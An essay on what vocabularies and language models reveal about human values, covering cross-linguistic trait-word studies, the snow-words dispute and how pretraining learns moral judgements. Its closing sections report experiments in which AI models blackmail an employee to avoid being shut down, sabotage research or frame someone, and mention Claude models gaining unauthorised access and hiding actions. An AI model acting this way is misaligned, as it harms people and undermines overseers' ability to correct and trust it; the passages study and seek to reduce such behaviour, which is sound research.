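For *Human Attribute Concepts* (2014), Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar chose 12 languages from 12 different families, among them Maa, Inuktitut, Hopi, Fijian and Kuna, a language of Panama and Colombia. The societies that spoke them ranged from egalitarian bands to chiefdoms. Each language had a dictionary with definitions in English, and two of the researchers read every entry and extracted a total of 16,857 terms that could describe a person. The team then looked for English words that appeared in the definitions for all 12 languages, treating forms such as "fool" and "foolish" as one word. They found 28, and another 41 that appeared for 11 of the 12.

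| Kind of concept | In all 12 languages | Some of those in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | good, bad, disobedient | evil, humble, love, gossip |
| Competence | useless, stupid | wise, foolish, clumsy |
| Looks and size | beautiful, big, large, small, heavy | handsome, fat, tall |
| Strength and health | alive, blind, sick, strong, tired, weak, well | dead, sleepy |
| Emotion | afraid, angry, ashamed, jealous, surprised | happy, troubled |
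| Age and social position | old, young | rich, poor, married, stranger |
| May not describe people in every language | cold, dirty, hard, hot | right, wrong, clean |

Words for character and ability were about as widespread as words for basic emotions. All 12 languages had words for "disobedient" and "stupid", while only ten had a word for "sad", and even fewer had words for disgust or contempt. But most of the recurring moral words are very general. "Honest", "kind", "generous" and "fair" are in neither group, although "liar" and "trustworthy" each appeared in ten languages.

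A word for disobedience shows that people in a society expect others to do as they are told and notice when they don't. It doesn't show how much they admire obedience, which could differ greatly between a band of equals and a chiefdom. Saucier and colleagues suggest that many of the recurring concepts reflect conditions of life in any human group. Every society has standards by which people can be good or bad, differences in wealth that make some rich and others poor, and attachments that a rival can threaten, which make some people jealous. If that is right, a recurring word shows that people everywhere face the same issue, though they may take different positions on it.

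Twelve languages are also a small sample of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. If a share *p* of all languages lacks a word, then

chance that all 12 sampled languages have it = (1 − *p*)^12

A concept found in all 12 languages could easily be missing from 5 per cent of languages, because a sample of 12 would have a 54 per cent chance of including none of the languages that lack it. Even if 22 per cent of languages lacked the concept, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

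Counting exact English words has another drawback. If half the dictionaries translate a word as "intelligent" and the other half use "smart", neither will appear universal. Wood and colleagues therefore looked for meanings instead, using 100 groups of near-synonyms that Goldberg had compiled for English. They took the terms from the same 12 languages, with second dictionaries for Kuna and Enga (a language of New Guinea). They also added a 13th language, Tsimane, whose speakers farm and forage in lowland Bolivia.

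Two raters agreed that nine concepts were present in all 13 languages: cheerfulness (which the researchers call positive affect), lethargy, rudeness, stinginess, deceit, sloth, fear, intelligence and stupidity. They agreed that six more were in at least 12: courage, pessimism, amiability, conceit, cunning and indecisiveness. Only fear, stupidity and lethargy (as "tired") were also among the earlier study's 28 concepts. "Good" and "bad" could not appear, because Goldberg's groups don't include them. A list of universal concepts therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as one concept.

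The most informative of the nine about values are rudeness, stinginess, deceit and sloth, four faults that make a person harder to live or work with. The opposite virtues, such as courtesy, generosity and honesty, are not on the list of 15. A researcher who searched only for words of praise could have concluded that many societies have no particular interest in honesty. The pattern fits the findings on German and English trait words, which include more words for faults in how people treat others than for the corresponding virtues.

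Some evidence from outside the dictionaries is also consistent with people widely disapproving of stinginess. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. Wood and colleagues report that only about 40 per cent of players across cultures give nothing, so most share something even though they could keep it all. The amounts they give differ between countries.

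### How dictionaries and English affect the counts

The 12 dictionaries in the first study had between about 4,200 and 30,000 entries, and those with more entries tended to have more words for people (r = 0.69). In the later study, the number of words for people in a language's dictionaries correlated at 0.84 with how many of the 100 concepts the raters found. They found 90 in Khoekhoe, a language of southern Africa, but only 34 each in Tsimane and Kuna.

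A language can seem to lack a word only because the dictionary is incomplete. Saucier and colleagues found 41 concepts in 11 of their 12 languages, and Kuna was the missing language for 20 of them. When Wood and colleagues added a second Kuna dictionary, with only 1,700 entries, they found 17 matches that the first had lacked.

Small omissions add up when a concept has to appear in every dictionary. Suppose all 12 languages have a word for a concept, and each dictionary has a 95 per cent chance of recording it. The chance that it appears in all 12 is 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, so a study that requires all 12 would miss nearly half of such concepts. The true number of universal concepts could therefore be well above 28 or nine.

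But some gaps are real. Michael Gurven, one of the researchers on the later study, has worked with the Tsimane since 1999. In 2018 he asked native speakers about 24 concepts that were common in the other languages but missing from the Tsimane dictionary. The speakers had no single word for any of the 24, and for 12 they had no translation that properly captured the idea.

Translating through English causes a different problem, because researchers can find a concept only if English has a word for it. Kusaal, a West African language, has one word for an elder sibling of the same sex and another for a younger one. If all 13 languages had made the same distinction, neither study would have found it by looking for English words for people's qualities. The definitions also depend on the translator's choices. When the two raters independently classified a random sample of 380 definitions, they chose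 the same concept for only 64 per cent of them.

Moral terms may be especially sensitive to who wrote the dictionary. A missionary wrote the Mara Chin dictionary, and the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that supports Bible translation, published the one for Wik-Mungkan, an Australian language. People who want to translate a sermon will look hard for local words for "evil", "humble" and "disobedient", and may settle for a word that only partly fits. This can't easily explain why all 13 languages have words for stinginess and sloth, but it is a reason to be careful about the agreement on more religious terms.

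Whether a language has a word for something also depends on how often people need to talk about it. *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, by Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues, compared more than a thousand concepts. Concepts whose words were used more often, averaged across dozens of languages, tended to have words in more of the several hundred languages checked. So the presence of a word for something in every language has some of the same weaknesses as evidence that word frequency has. If every sampled language has a word for deceit, that is good evidence that people everywhere have to deal with deceit. Since "deceitful" is a criticism, it is also fair evidence that they dislike deceit, provided the local words are as critical as the English translation.

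### The dispute over words for snow

Researchers have compared how much different peoples care about something by looking at lexical elaboration, the degree to which a language devotes more of its vocabulary to a concept than other languages do. The best-known example is the claim that the Inuit have many words for snow.

Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’* reports that the anthropologist Franz Boas returned from Baffin Island in 1884 and counted four words for snow in the local Inuit language. The number grew as people repeated the story, and by 1984 a *New York Times* editorial credited the Inuit with 100 synonyms. The linguist Laura Martin traced this history in 1986, and Geoffrey Pullum later made her critique famous in an essay that called the claim a hoax. According to Language Log's *Linguistic relativity*, he argued that Inuit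 languages and English have about the same number of roots for snow. Inuit speakers can build one long word from a root where English speakers would use a phrase, so the number of words for snow depends on what one counts as a word.

In 2025 Khishigsuren, Kemp and two colleagues tested many such claims at once in *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages*. They collected 1,574 dictionaries that translate between English and 616 other languages, and measured how much of each dictionary concerned a given concept. In simplified form,

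share for "snow" = times "snow" appears in the dictionary / size of the dictionary

A language scores high for snow if mentions of snow, as a share of its dictionary's entries, are high compared with other languages. Using shares instead of totals keeps long dictionaries from scoring higher just because of their length. A dictionary of 5,000 entries that mentions snow 25 times has a share of 0.5 per cent, while one of 50,000 entries that mentions it 100 times has a share of 0.2 per cent. The correction is imperfect because the large dictionaries of languages with a long written tradition contain many obscure terms, which reduce the share of everyday subjects.

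The researchers found 163 claims about elaboration in earlier work, such as that Mongolian has many words related to horses. Their measure supported 147 of them. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut scored highest for snow among the 616 languages. Two other Inuit languages also scored highly, and Scots and Japanese were in the top 20.

This supports the idea that snow has an unusual place in Inuit vocabulary, but it doesn't answer Pullum, because the researchers didn't count words for snow. Many of the dictionaries were in copyright, so Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues had only the number of times each English word appeared in them (*Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?*, 2025). A Mongolian verb meaning "to hobble a horse" therefore counts towards "horse", and so does any example sentence that mentions a horse. The researchers removed words that are especially common in example sentences,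 such as "woman" and "father", but some errors remained. The top concepts for Plautdietsch, a German dialect spoken by Mennonites, include "of", "the" and "and".

David Eddyshaw made the strongest criticism in a comment on Languagehat's *Languages and Concepts*. Kusaal has two basic words for millet, one for the ordinary variety and one for a fast-growing type. It also has words for millet beer, millet porridge and grinding millet, so he argued that the measure would find "five words for millet". Kusaal also forms many compounds from the element for "person", such as the words for a tall person and a short person. By the same reasoning, he joked, people must be unusually important in Kusaasi culture.

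His objection shows that the scores can't be read as numbers of synonyms. It matters less if the scores are used only to show which subjects come up often in a dictionary. Millet is the staple food of Kusaal speakers, so even the faulty count would reflect something important in their lives.

Another commenter described a Yiddish dictionary with about 60 words whose definitions include "horse". Some were teamsters' slang and others were thieves' slang, and another major dictionary apparently omits most of them. Transporting goods by horse was a common Jewish trade, but the commenter thought it would be odd to infer that horses were central to Yiddish-speaking culture. A language gets a high score even if only one occupation uses the words.

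### Values, surroundings or work?

Surroundings clearly explain part of why some languages have more words for a subject than others. *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* (Regier, Carstensen and Kemp, 2016) examined nearly 300 languages and found that those with one word for both snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer places. The top-scoring languages for snow in the 2025 study all come from snowy regions. Work matters too. In *Comparing Lexicons*, Majid cites the large cattle vocabularies of East African herders and the detailed geographical terms of seafaring peoples, but warns that the relationship between vocabulary and culture is not straightforward.

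Words for rain don't follow the same pattern as words for snow. Some of the highest scores belong to languages such as Shona, Nyanja and East Taa, which are spoken in parts of southern Africa with only moderate rainfall. East Taa has a respectful way of addressing thunder to bring rain, and a word for a ritual of sprinkling water or urine for the same purpose. Kemp and colleagues suggest that people need rain to survive and so talk about it even when there is none. In this case, vocabulary reflects what people want as well as what they see. But wanting rain is closer to being thirsty than to holding a value, because it doesn't give anyone a standard for judging how others behave.

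The results for more abstract concepts are closer to values but harder to explain. The study supported earlier claims that Japanese has many words related to duty and obligation, and that Hindi has many related to love. It also found that rapture was prominent in Portuguese and agony in Hindi. Kemp told Scientific American "I'm not sure if anybody knows" when asked what history could have produced such patterns.

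Japanese speakers may have many words for duty because they prize it. They may also have had many kinds of debt and rank to keep apart, whether or not they liked them. Or the foreign scholars who compiled the dictionaries may have found Japanese ideas of duty fascinating and recorded every term. The 147 confirmed claims are about vocabulary, so they don't show which explanation is right. A researcher would need to find out whether speakers of languages with high scores for duty give it more weight in surveys, or sacrifice more to fulfil it.

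The researchers differ in emphasis. Kemp described the scores as a way to sense what a society's members "prioritize and value", while Khishigsuren, the study's lead author, said that we cannot learn about speakers' culture from elaboration alone. The evidence supports her caution. Some of the dictionaries are centuries old and may reflect colonists' interest in trade or in translating the Bible. Using English as the common language also affects which concepts can get a score. Chinese has a single word, *xiao*, for the respect and care that children owe their parents. Dictionaries usually translate it into English as "filial piety", so a count would add it to the score for "piety", along with words for religious devotion.

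High elaboration is therefore good evidence that some group of speakers has needed to make fine distinctions about a subject. For a concept such as duty, it is a reason to investigate people's values, but it can't replace that investigation.

### Equivalents with different meanings

Both kinds of count treat words with the same English translation as having the same meaning. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent much of her career arguing that they often don't. She tries to explain each word using a small set of simple terms that, in her view, every language has. These include "good", "bad", "big" and "small". Saucier and colleagues found all four in the dictionaries of all 12 languages, which supports her view of those words. She uses the simple terms to analyse what she calls a culture's key words, which are common, appear in many set phrases and are central to areas such as moral judgment.

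"Fair" is one of her key words for English. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she argues that it has no exact equivalent even in other European languages and belongs to a modern English-speaking way of thinking about cooperation. On her account, people who call something unfair are appealing to rules that everyone involved could accept, as players accept the rules of a game. German speakers borrowed "fair" from English, which suggests that they found their own words insufficient.

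Wierzbicka's argument is more convincing about the meaning of "fair" than about the value. A French child who gets the smaller slice of cake will complain that it is not *juste*, a word that also covers much of what English speakers call "just" or "correct". An English child would object to the same thing, using a word with a different range of meanings. Her analysis does create a difficulty for questionnaires, because if "fair" combines several ideas that other languages separate, people who answer a translated question about fairness may be answering different questions. Moral foundations researchers ran into a similar problem when they had to split fairness into equality and proportionality.

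The word "immoral" and its usual Chinese translation, *bu daode*, can differ greatly in use. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Emma Buchtel and colleagues asked ordinary people in China and in Western countries for examples of immoral behaviour, then studied which acts others would call immoral. Western participants tied the word closely to harm. Chinese participants were more likely to use *bu daode* for uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street, than for exceptionally harmful acts.

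The study shows that *bu daode* and "immoral" cover different parts of the range of bad behaviour. It does not show that Chinese people mind spitting more than murder, since they can condemn a murder as a crime or an atrocity without calling it *bu daode*, just as English speakers can condemn a massacre without calling it "naughty". A researcher who counts *bu daode* in Chinese newspapers and "immoral" in British ones would therefore be comparing different subjects. The difference could still be evidence about values, because it may mean that Chinese speakers regard good manners as part of being a good person, while many Westerners see them as separate. To test that, researchers would have to ask both groups how they judge the behaviour without relying on either word.

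Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan measured such differences on a larger scale in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), using word vectors for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They found the closest neighbours of each meaning in one language and checked whether the translated words were similarly close in another. For instance, if "honest" is near "sincere" and "loyal" in English, its translation should be near theirs if the word means the same in both languages.

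Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships matched best in meaning across languages. Words for natural things, common actions and manufactured objects matched much less well, which is surprising if we expect words for visible things to mean the same everywhere. Languages matched more closely when they shared a history, or when their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

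That last result is good evidence that word meanings vary with how people live, but only indirect evidence that they vary with what people value. The researchers' measure of cultural distance comes from records of societies' housing, labour, marriage and political systems, according to *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, a 2026 study that used the same distances. Two societies can build similar houses and have similar marriage customs but disagree about how much a person owes to strangers.

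Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, report that languages are more alike in how they connect closely related meanings than in how they connect distant ones. If this holds for moral words, speakers of most languages will connect honesty with sincerity, but they may disagree about whether honesty has much to do with cleanliness or good manners. Buchtel's results for "immoral" look like a difference in how languages connect distant meanings.

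### What a missing word shows

People often take a missing word as a sign that a language's speakers lack the idea or don't care about it. The anthropologist Robert Levy made a careful version of this argument in *Tahitians* (1973), based on his fieldwork in the Society Islands. He reported that Tahitian had many words for kinds of anger but no general word for sadness. People who had suffered a loss tended to say that they felt heavy, tired or unwell, and might look for a physical or spiritual cause. Levy called emotions like sadness "hypocognised", meaning that a culture gives its members few concepts for recognising and discussing them, and emotions like anger "hypercognised", meaning that it gives them many.

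Levy recognised sadness in Tahitians from what had happened to them and how they behaved, so they could feel sad without a word for it. He claimed that people without a ready concept for a feeling interpret it differently and may not connect it with its cause. The Hmong and Kuna dictionaries also had no word that the compilers translated as "sad", but that is no reason to think that Hmong parents don't grieve for a child.

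The same reply applies to values. Lynne Murphy, a linguist who commented on the 2025 study, points out that any language should allow its speakers to talk about anything. English has no single word for the Marshallese *jatbo*, but English speakers can say "smell of damp clothing". Saucier and colleagues make a similar point about *Schadenfreude*, the German word for pleasure in someone else's misfortune. English speakers understand the idea, and the researchers think that whether a language has a word "says more about habit than about ability".

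Eddyshaw reversed the argument by imagining a Kusaasi linguist who looks through an English dictionary for the three Kusaal words for siblings. The linguist finds no equivalents and might decide that brothers and sisters don't matter to the British and Americans. English speakers would object that they love their siblings and just don't need to mention who is older. Speakers of other languages can object in the same way when an English speaker finds no word for fairness or privacy in a dictionary of their language.

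People can also act on a value that they have no standard expression for. Cha'palaa speakers, who have no conventional way of saying "thank you", still help one another when asked. American women valued being able to work without unwanted sexual advances from their bosses long before activists popularised the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s. They showed it by complaining, avoiding certain men or leaving their jobs.

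But that example also suggests that Levy was partly right. Once the term existed, women could recognise that others had had the same experience, and lawyers could name what they wanted courts to forbid. A word makes a standard easier to teach, appeal to and enforce. *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* (Rissman, Liu and Lupyan, 2023) reports experimental evidence consistent with this. Chinese and English speakers gave a partner clues to a group of things, and the partner chose the right items more often when their language had a word for the whole group, even though speakers of both languages could have described it in a phrase. Having the word made no measurable difference to how similar people thought the things were. Lacking a word therefore hindered communication more than thought, at least for the everyday categories in the experiment.

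A missing word may therefore reflect how a community discusses a value and passes it on, even if individuals hold the value firmly. How strong this evidence is depends on the language. Khoekhoe had words for 90 of Goldberg's 100 groups, so a gap there is unusual enough to need explaining. Tsimane had words for only 34, so a gap there is weaker evidence of indifference. Treating every gap as indifference would imply that Tsimane speakers don't care about most of the qualities that English speakers notice in one another.

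Wood and colleagues propose a better test. When a language has no word for a quality, researchers could describe the quality to its speakers and ask how much it matters in a friend or work partner. They could also check whether people in that society differ in the quality at all, since people may not name a standard that everyone meets. If speakers said the quality mattered little and did nothing when someone lacked it, the missing word would be consistent with a real difference in values. If they rated it highly and shunned people who lacked it, the missing word would reflect only a difference in vocabulary.

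## What a pretrained model learns about values from text

Dictionaries and word counts leave out most of the context in which people use words. A language model trains on whole texts, so it can learn what people write after a theft as well as how often they write "honest". It can also learn about a quality that has no word of its own, if people describe it in phrases.

### Predicting the next token

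In pretraining, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The lower the probability it gave to the token that the writer actually used, the larger the penalty. For a text of *T* tokens,

loss = −(1/*T*) × sum over *t* of ln p(token *t* | the tokens before it)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A token that the model had given a probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69, and one that it had given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average penalty smaller.

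The model gets the lowest average penalty by matching how often writers use each word, not by putting all its probability on the most likely one. Suppose 30 per cent of writers complete a certain sentence with "honest". If we score only whether the next word is "honest", a model that gives it a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. The penalty would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.1. The writers the model learns to match include those who lie, boast or admire cruelty.

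This explains why a model learns more than word frequency. A word's overall frequency depends on the contexts in which it could appear:

p(word) = sum over contexts of p(context) × p(word | context)

A word count measures only the left side. Next-token prediction trains the model on the last term, which is what people write once a subject has come up. The model also learns something about how common each context is, because it has to predict the words of the context too, but it doesn't have to combine the two terms into one number.

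### A rare word after a story of betrayal

Suppose that "treachery" makes up one in every million words. Suppose also that one word in every 100,000 comes at the point in a story where a man has sold his friends to the police and the narrator names what they could not forgive. If that word is "treachery" 5 per cent of the time, these contexts supply 0.00001 × 0.05, or 0.5 uses per million words, and all other contexts supply the other 0.5.

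After the story, the word is 50,000 times as likely as it is on average. When it appears, a model that has learned only overall frequencies receives a penalty of 13.8, compared with 3.0 for a model that uses the story. Training therefore strongly favours a model that connects selling one's friends with treachery, however rare the word is.

Now suppose writers lose interest in the subject and produce half as many stories of betrayal. The frequency of "treachery" falls from 1 to 0.75 per million words, and someone counting words might conclude that people had come to care less about loyalty. The 5 per cent that the model learned would stay the same. A model can therefore avoid some of the errors that a changing mix of books causes in counts of virtue words.

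It can also learn how people react. In the shop where the staff wrote "punctual" ten times as often as "honest", a sentence about a colleague who came in late might continue with somebody covering for him, while one about a colleague who took £40 from the till might continue with nobody speaking to him again. A model trained on the staff's conversations would learn to predict these continuations, which reflect the staff's priorities much better than the two word counts do.

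How often a context appears still matters, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Mistakes in a context that makes up one position in 100,000 hardly affect that average, so training does less to correct them. The model can partly make up for this by generalising from similar contexts, such as stories of adultery or broken contracts.

### Concerns that nobody writes down

Every context in the formula is a piece of text. A model can learn how people respond to a theft that someone has described, but it has no examples of the many times a person could have stolen something, didn't, and never mentioned it, such as when a nurse never considers taking a patient's ring.

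More text of the same kind would not show why a topic goes unmentioned. Two villages might never write about theft, one because stealing is unthinkable there and the other because nobody owns anything worth taking. If their texts are the same, a model trained on either village's texts will make the same predictions. To tell the villages apart, researchers would need to ask the residents about theft, or leave a purse in the road and see whether anyone takes it.

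Tests with colours show that language models can inherit the gaps left in text by reporting bias, the tendency not to mention what is normal. *The World of an Octopus* asked people to judge the colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with how often texts mentioned each colour and with language models' predictions. The predictions matched the texts better than they matched people's judgments.

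Those models date from 2021 or earlier, and a current model will readily say that ripe bananas are yellow. Texts contain enough indirect evidence for a model to learn this, such as advice to wait until green bananas ripen. They contain similar evidence about values. A model trained on millions of complaints that someone "didn't even apologise" can learn the standard behind them without anyone picking out the complaints by hand. But a model that answers a direct question correctly may still fail to give an unspoken standard its proper weight when nobody asks about it.

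People who write little cause a different problem. When a text doesn't reveal who is speaking, the best prediction is an average over the groups who might have written it:

p(word | context) = sum over groups of p(group | context) × p(word | context, group)

Suppose half of a country's people live in towns and half in villages, but townspeople write 95 per cent of the text. When writers mention a daughter who has moved away from her ageing parents, townspeople approve 80 per cent of the time and villagers 20 per cent. If nothing in the text indicates where the writer lives, the model should assign approval a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, although only half the population approves.

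When the text shows that a villager is speaking, the model can move its prediction towards 20 per cent, but only if it has learned from enough texts by villagers. Otherwise its prediction depends on how townspeople portray villagers. Most of the Maasai and Senoufo participants in the study of trait words in nine languages could not read, so a model would learn what such communities admire largely from the writing of missionaries, anthropologists and journalists.

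### Trait words inside a language model

In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) ran an early test of how much a model learns about personality words. They gave Microsoft's DeBERTa the 435 familiar adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had analysed using people's ratings. DeBERTa learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token, but it also learns which words suit which contexts.

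For each adjective, the researchers gave DeBERTa a sentence in which people close to the speaker describe the speaker's personality using the adjective and two blanks. The model represents what might fill the blanks as a list of 1,024 numbers. If it predicts similar words for "kind" and "generous", their lists will be similar. The researchers correlated the adjectives across these numbers, much as other psychologists correlate them across people, and extracted components in the usual way. They compared the result with 899 sets of ratings in which people had described themselves or someone they knew.

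The first three components from the model matched the first three from the ratings with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. They resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, the three factors that De Raad's team had found to recur across languages. Neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) and openness appeared only weakly. The model's fourth component mixed the two, with words such as "emotional" and "philosophical", and the fifth was the main component for only seven adjectives.

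The agreement is considerable for a model that has not rated people, but looser than the figures may suggest. Cutler and Condon cite a guideline that counts a coefficient between 0.85 and 0.94 as fair similarity, and only the first component reaches that range. When they combined the results from eight different sentences, the three coefficients rose to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81. Of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, 75.1 per cent had correlations with the same sign in both sets of data, whereas about half would be expected to match if the signs were unrelated and evenly split. Many of the mismatched pairs were barely correlated in the ratings.

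The researchers tried many models and sentences before choosing the ones they reported, which could have made the result look stronger than it was. They checked for this by varying the sentence, the word list and the model. When they used all 17,913 distinct terms from Allport and Odbert's list, the first three components reappeared but the later ones changed. One of the eight sentences, about a man who adopts a persona when he feels most authentic, blurred the second and third components.

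The model placed some words better than the raters did. Its closest neighbours for "transparent" were "candid", "frank" and "truthful", while the closest in the human ratings were "animated", "gossipy" and "meek". The model also made mistakes, such as placing "weariless" near "dull" and "lethargic".

Cutler and Condon take the results as strong evidence that personality ratings largely reflect how similar words are in meaning. That would support Uher's complaint that psychologists have studied words more than people. But texts also describe real people, and a model could have learned from thousands of novels and obituaries that generous people tend to be courteous. The experiment can't separate what the words mean from what writers have noticed about the people they describe.

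Like factor analysis of human ratings, the result shows which qualities go together but not how much anyone cares about them. Current models are much better at interpreting language, so mistakes like "weariless" should be rarer, but a similarity score would still not measure importance. The later study that found five value factors in models scored the models' advice instead of the similarity of words.

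### Moral judgements and slants

In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues looked for approval and disapproval directly, and reported a "moral direction" in BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model from Google. They turned phrases about actions into vectors and used principal component analysis to find a line that separated things people should do from things they shouldn't. Positions along this line agreed well with people's judgments, although nobody had trained the model to rate actions. The researchers also used the line to steer another model, GPT-2, away from abusive text.

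This was good evidence that ordinary text contains moral judgements that a model can learn without instruction. But a single line summarises them crudely. Telling a dying man a comforting lie is both kind and dishonest, and one score can't show that conflict. The method is now mainly of historical interest, because anyone can ask a current model about the lie and get an answer that weighs both sides. That answer is less direct evidence of what the model learned from text, though, because it also reflects post-training, the later training that shapes how a pretrained model answers and behaves.

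Text also carries biases that few writers would endorse. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used word vectors from more than 630 billion words of web text collected in May 2017. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were 0.465 standard deviations closer to the words for men than to the words for women. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of a word for people and a word for men would be more similar than a random pair of a word for people and a word for women about 63 per cent of the time.

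They found smaller differences in the same direction for 538 trait words and for 252 verbs that describe what people do. Words for women were also closer to traits people associate with women than to traits they associate with men, while words for men were about equally close to both. The texts more often portrayed women as having particular traits, whereas men could have any trait.

These figures describe how writers use words and don't show that writers care less about women's welfare. But if texts about what "people" want are disproportionately about men, a model trained on them may treat men's concerns as everyone's and women's as a special case.

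The figures from Bailey and colleagues don't apply directly to current models. Their study used static vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence, whereas current models calculate a new representation from the surrounding text. Post-training can also change how a model writes about men and women. A suitable test today would have a model continue many stories about "a person" or "a customer" and count how often that person is a man. It would be worth running the test on both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, since only the pretrained model's results would show what came from the text.

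### Knowing a value and acting on it

A model can predict what people condemn and still do it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The experiments placed models in fictional situations that offered an unethical way to reach a goal. In one, an AI system with access to a company's emails learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes responded to such dilemmas with blackmail.

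The models resorted to blackmail even though they had learned that it is wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical piece of reasoning in which the model acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but decides to go ahead because being shut down would prevent it from serving its assigned goal. A vocabulary test, or a direct question about whether blackmail is acceptable, could easily have missed the problem.

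Next-token prediction suggests how this can happen. Most writers condemn blackmail when asked whether it is wrong, but many writers of stories about an AI facing shutdown have made the AI fight back. A model can predict both kinds of text accurately, and when it acts as the AI in such a story, its prediction of how the story continues may govern what it does.

Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely what went wrong. When they trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the training meant to make the models harmless consisted of conversations with a user. It hardly covered tasks in which a model uses software tools. They argue that on such tasks the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of it probably from science fiction, and treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story.

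They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they changed the name of the AI in one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. Second, they trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it general chat training. The model misbehaved significantly less often, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

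The second experiment is the stronger evidence, because it changed the model's expectations about AIs without changing the later training. It doesn't prove that science fiction originally caused the misbehaviour, because good examples could reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause.

### Training on reasons and on documents about values

The researchers then compared several kinds of training material. Most of the rates below are averages over three temptations: blackmail, sabotaging a rival's research and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail and has a different starting point.

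| Training material | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 22% | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

The examples in the first row always showed the right choice but helped only a little. Adding reasons to the same kind of choice helped much more. The advice was less like the test, because the user had to decide what to do and the AI only discussed it, but 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

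The documents in the last row come closest to teaching values by describing them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write many documents based on this text, in the style of ordinary pretraining material, and trained on them in the same way. Models learned the facts about the constitution better from these documents than from chats with the same content. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning from documents, while a chat in which the assistant supplies unfamiliar facts may teach the model to make things up.

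A model might simply memorise such documents. To check, the researchers compared several experimental models and found that those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. They concluded that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content. But the models had trained on different amounts of material, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour independently.

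Another result shows a gap between knowing values and adopting them. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted after further training on good answers, and even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model that Anthropic released. Similarly, a person can explain a religion's teachings without believing them.

These experiments give considerable support to the view that text already contains a usable picture of human values. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice it had written itself, so the model could already describe good conduct that it didn't reliably follow. Also, 3 million tokens about other dilemmas seem unlikely to have taught a model from scratch why blackmail is wrong. The training probably made it apply judgements it could already express.

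But the model did not get all of this from pretraining. It had already gone through post-training, and it was given the relevant part of the constitution when it revised its advice. Without that revision, the trained model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. People had also chosen the constitution's contents. Pretraining text includes swindlers' sales pitches as well as their victims' complaints, and the loss rewards a model for predicting both.

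That is the strongest argument for the other view, that text records only what people say about values. The record is rich enough for a model to recognise treachery, explain what is wrong with it and advise a user against it. But it doesn't determine which of its many speakers the model should resemble, and it leaves out people who never wrote anything. Text is a much safer basis for a model that explains common moral ideas than for one that represents the views of a whole population.

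Opinions also differ about the finished models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned". Evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want, but found the choice close. This is one researcher's impression, and evhub is also very worried about future models in the same post.

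### How far the training carries over

Good behaviour on a test doesn't show that a model will act on the same value elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on situations closely resembling the test, misbehaviour on the test fell, but scores on separate behavioural audits did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those in its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew more on reasons, documents and varied situations.

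The broader methods carried over better. Training on advice given in chats improved behaviour in tasks with software tools, and the benefits of the constitution documents survived later training that rewarded harmless behaviour. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. However, the researchers tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that the methods may not work as well on more capable ones.

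Serious problems remain. In a more recent post from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards present-day safety work, partly to find the causes of such behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape later models. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

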